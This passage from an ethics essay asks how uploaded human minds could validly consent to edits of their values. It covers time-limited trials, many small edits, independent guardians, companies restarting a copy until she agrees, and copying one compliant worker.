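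The copy's answer would be very good evidence of whether the edit suited the person Ana used to be, as long as the copy had no reason to distort it. It wouldn't be Ana's consent, because it comes a year late and the copy has no authority over edits to someone else.

Once the saved copy is awake, she is arguably a separate person with interests of her own, which could affect her answer. If the court will stop running her as soon as she approves of the edit, she has a reason to disapprove, or at least to ask for a long adjournment. She has another reason to disapprove if doing so would get her Ana's job and savings. The court could promise to keep her running on the same terms whatever she says. This would make her answer more trustworthy, but each consultation would then add another person who needs a machine to run on.

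The company could also edit a copy first and let Ana meet the copy before deciding, much like the meeting Franklin-Hall imagines for dementia. But the edited copy would be devoted to the company and would want Ana to sign. A commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death*, an essay about values that drift over time, suggested that two such versions might exchange only text, limited to if-then statements with probabilities. The commenter wasn't sure that even this would prevent brainwashing.

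### A trial that ends by itself

A trial would let Ana find out what an edit is like without creating a second person. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, distinguishes changes that are merely temporary, like a cold, from changes that someone can control. Many effects of a brain stimulator stop soon after it is turned off, so a patient can experience the altered state and then decide whether to return to it. Pugh offers this as a way around L. A. Paul's problem of choosing an experience one can't yet imagine. The Dutch patient had experienced both mania and immobility when he made his choice.

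If the idea is extended to uploads, Ana could try the craving edit for a month. A technician would then undo it but leave her memories of the month, and she would decide whether to have the edit permanently. Running a copy saved before the trial instead would not work, because the copy would remember nothing of the trial.

If Ana tried the devotion edit, she might refuse to let the technician undo it. Schermer (2011), in *Ethical issues in deep brain stimulation*, cites reports of patients whose stimulators made them manic and who refused to have the settings changed because they didn't realise anything was wrong. Schermer thinks doctors may intervene if such a patient is incompetent and doing severe harm, provided nothing milder would work. Devoted Ana is competent and isn't harming anybody. Meier and D'Sa hold that competent patients may refuse to change the setting and still keep their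 right to choose a treatment, so by medical standards she could keep the edit.

The trial should therefore end without anyone needing her permission. Ana would consent to one month of devotion, and only Ana with her old values back could extend it. This is a Ulysses contract, but easier to defend than most because it is short, it brings back the woman who made it, and she can choose the edit again the next day. Even so, the technician would be editing the mind of a competent person who says no. Anyone who extends Sun's view from bodies to minds should conclude that this wrongs devoted Ana, and that nobody should start such a trial.

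Trials also need to be short. Pugh describes research on patients who kept some of the benefit after doctors turned off stimulators that had run for more than four and a half years. An earlier study had found no such lasting effect after six months. If the trial ran long, Ana could form habits and friendships that depended on the edit, and the technician would find it harder to remove. The company could also make the trial month unusually pleasant, with light work and friendly people, so that Ana wrongly credited the edit for how much she enjoyed it.

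### Many small edits

The company could offer a series of small edits instead of one large edit with a trial, and ask for Ana's consent each time. She could stop as soon as she disliked the direction. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), by the blogger Scott Alexander, shows what can go wrong. It adapts Yudkowsky's story of Gandhi and the murder pill. Alexander's Gandhi is offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. He then gets the same offer again, when he is already slightly less reluctant to murder than he was the first time.

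Suppose the original Gandhi is willing to lose 5% of his pacifism but no more. After five pills, the man deciding about the sixth is 95% Gandhi, who cares a little less about pacifism and doesn't mind going down to 90%. If each Gandhi accepts a loss of five points, he reaches zero after twenty rounds of five pills. He has agreed to every pill, but the original Gandhi would have been horrified by the result.

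The devotion edit could work the same way. If each version of Ana is content to become five points more devoted on a hundred-point scale, twenty edits will take her to complete devotion.

Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a stopping point at the start and get someone else to enforce it. He could hand his most treasured possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill. Similarly, Ana could tell an outside technician to allow only one small edit. She has to set the limit before the first edit. Alexander points out that 95% Gandhi will want to make the same kind of commitment at 90%.

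A fixed limit will sometimes prevent a good change, since people also become more patient or less religious in small steps. Small steps are safer when they don't alter the values that Ana uses to judge them. She could have a tenth of her craving removed each month, and if her patience for archive searches began to decline, she would still care about her work and could stop.

### A guardian the company can't edit

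Ana might instead ask an outside guardian to decide whether an edit may go ahead. Meier and D'Sa consider whether a doctor could compare Ruth's two answers with her life story and see which fits better. They doubt that most doctors know their patients well enough. A relative would know more, but could bring other considerations into the decision, and Ruth would have to agree to involve them. Ana's sister would quickly notice that devotion to a hosting company was out of character for Ana, but she might favor the craving edit too readily if Ana owed her money.

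A professional guardian would have to be independent of the company. Writing about brain stimulation research, Schermer quotes a 2010 article by Joseph Fins and Nicholas Schiff, which warns that a few researchers depend on even fewer manufacturers for their equipment. Schermer adds that disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. A guardian who could inspect Ana's file only with her host's permission would depend on the host in much the same way.

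An uploaded guardian could read the file faster than a biological one, but the company might edit her too. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector who has full access to a computer, reports whether anybody is committing a crime there, and then discards her memories to protect the occupants' privacy. Her source code could be public so that everyone could check how she worked. Using such an inspector to approve edits would go beyond their proposal. She would also forget any edit she had refused, so the company could ask her again unless somebody else kept her reports.

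A biological guardian is safer in this respect because the company can't restart her. The company could still show her a doctored version of Ana's file, so she would need her own technician and direct access to the machine.

Even a perfectly independent guardian should only be able to veto an edit, not consent to it on Ana's behalf. Ana is competent, so neither a guardian's approval nor hypothetical consent can replace her final say. An overcautious guardian might block the craving edit and leave Ana losing money every Friday, so there should be some way to appeal a veto. But if the company may approach a new guardian after every veto, it will eventually find a lenient one. If one guardian in ten would approve the devotion edit, the company has about a 90% chance of getting an approval by asking 22 guardians.

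### Asking until she agrees

The company can use the same trick on Ana herself, and much more easily. Suppose a saved copy of her would accept the devotion edit in only 1% of runs. An emulation given exactly the same starting state and input might give the same answer every time, so the company varies the wording, the time of day or some random noise. Whenever she refuses, it restarts her from the saved copy and asks again.

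If the runs are independent, the chance that she refuses in all *n* runs is 0.99^*n*. For 300 runs that is about 0.049, so the company has about a 95% chance of getting at least one yes. The table also shows the chances if she is a tenth as likely to agree.

| Number of runs | Chance of a yes if she accepts 1 time in 100 | Chance of a yes if she accepts 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
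| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

A firmer refusal only makes the company work longer. If each conversation lasts ten minutes, 300 of them take 50 hours on one machine, or ten minutes on 300 machines.

The Ana who finally says yes is sincere. She remembers one polite conversation, and she may pass every test of capacity and information. An unlikely yes can still count, as when a man has a good day and accepts a job he would turn down on most others. But the company expects about 297 refusals in 300 runs, and it discards all of them. If refusing only means that Ana forgets and the company asks again, she has no way to refuse.

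An obvious countermeasure is to have an outside body record every request and count the refusals. Schermer reports similar proposals for an independent registry of brain stimulation trials and single cases, so that people don't hear only about the successes. A log of requests to uploaded people is an extrapolation from those proposals, and its value depends on how the outside body uses the count.

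Suppose the company accepts Ana's consent if most of the recorded answers are yes. With 3 acceptances and 297 refusals, it doesn't have her consent. But it could save one of the willing Anas just after she agreed and ask her the same question 300 more times. If she agrees every time, the log will contain a majority of acceptances, 303 to 297.

A better rule is that one refusal settles the matter until Ana, running normally and remembering that she refused, chooses to reopen it. Under this rule, the company's chance of success stays at 1% however many times it restarts her to make her forget the refusal.

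The company could get round this rule by rehearsing on a hidden copy of Ana. It could try hundreds of sales pitches until it found one that the copy accepts 80% of the time, then put that pitch to Ana officially. The log would show one request and one acceptance. To prevent this, the outside body must control every run of Ana's file, perhaps by encrypting it and holding the key. It could also have an examiner ask her in different words, so that a pitch that relied on exact phrasing would fail. Neither measure helps much if the company already has an unencrypted copy and somewhere to run it in secret.

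### One willing person, copied a million times

A host can also get all the consent it wants without restarting anyone. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if employers wanted unusually compliant workers, such a person could copy herself until the copies formed "an enormous exploited underclass". Suppose a host offers 10,000 uploaded archivists a job that pays only their running costs, and 9,999 turn it down. The host hires the one who accepts and, with her permission, makes a million copies of her. If it then surveyed its staff, it would find that everyone had agreed to the terms.

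There was no cheating here for a log of refusals to expose. Counting original people instead of copies would show that only one archivist in 10,000 accepted the terms, but the host doesn't need the others' permission to hire her. The other archivists may soon have to accept the same terms, since they can't compete with a million copies who work for nothing.

Some of the copies might change their minds after a year or two. The host could then retire them and start new ones from the version saved on the day the woman agreed, so that its workforce never lived long enough to regret the job. Each copy should at least be able to resign and go on living somewhere else, which would make replacing copies this way more expensive.

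Rules about what employers may offer would probably do more than further checks on consent. Bostrom and Shulman think that regulations such as minimum wage laws may need to apply inside computers when most people live there. If every copy had to receive a decent wage, the host would gain much less by choosing the most compliant archivist. A law could also forbid hosts from employing anyone they had edited to be devoted to them. An archivist who really wanted to love her work could still ask for the edit, but she would have to get it from someone who had no use for her labour.
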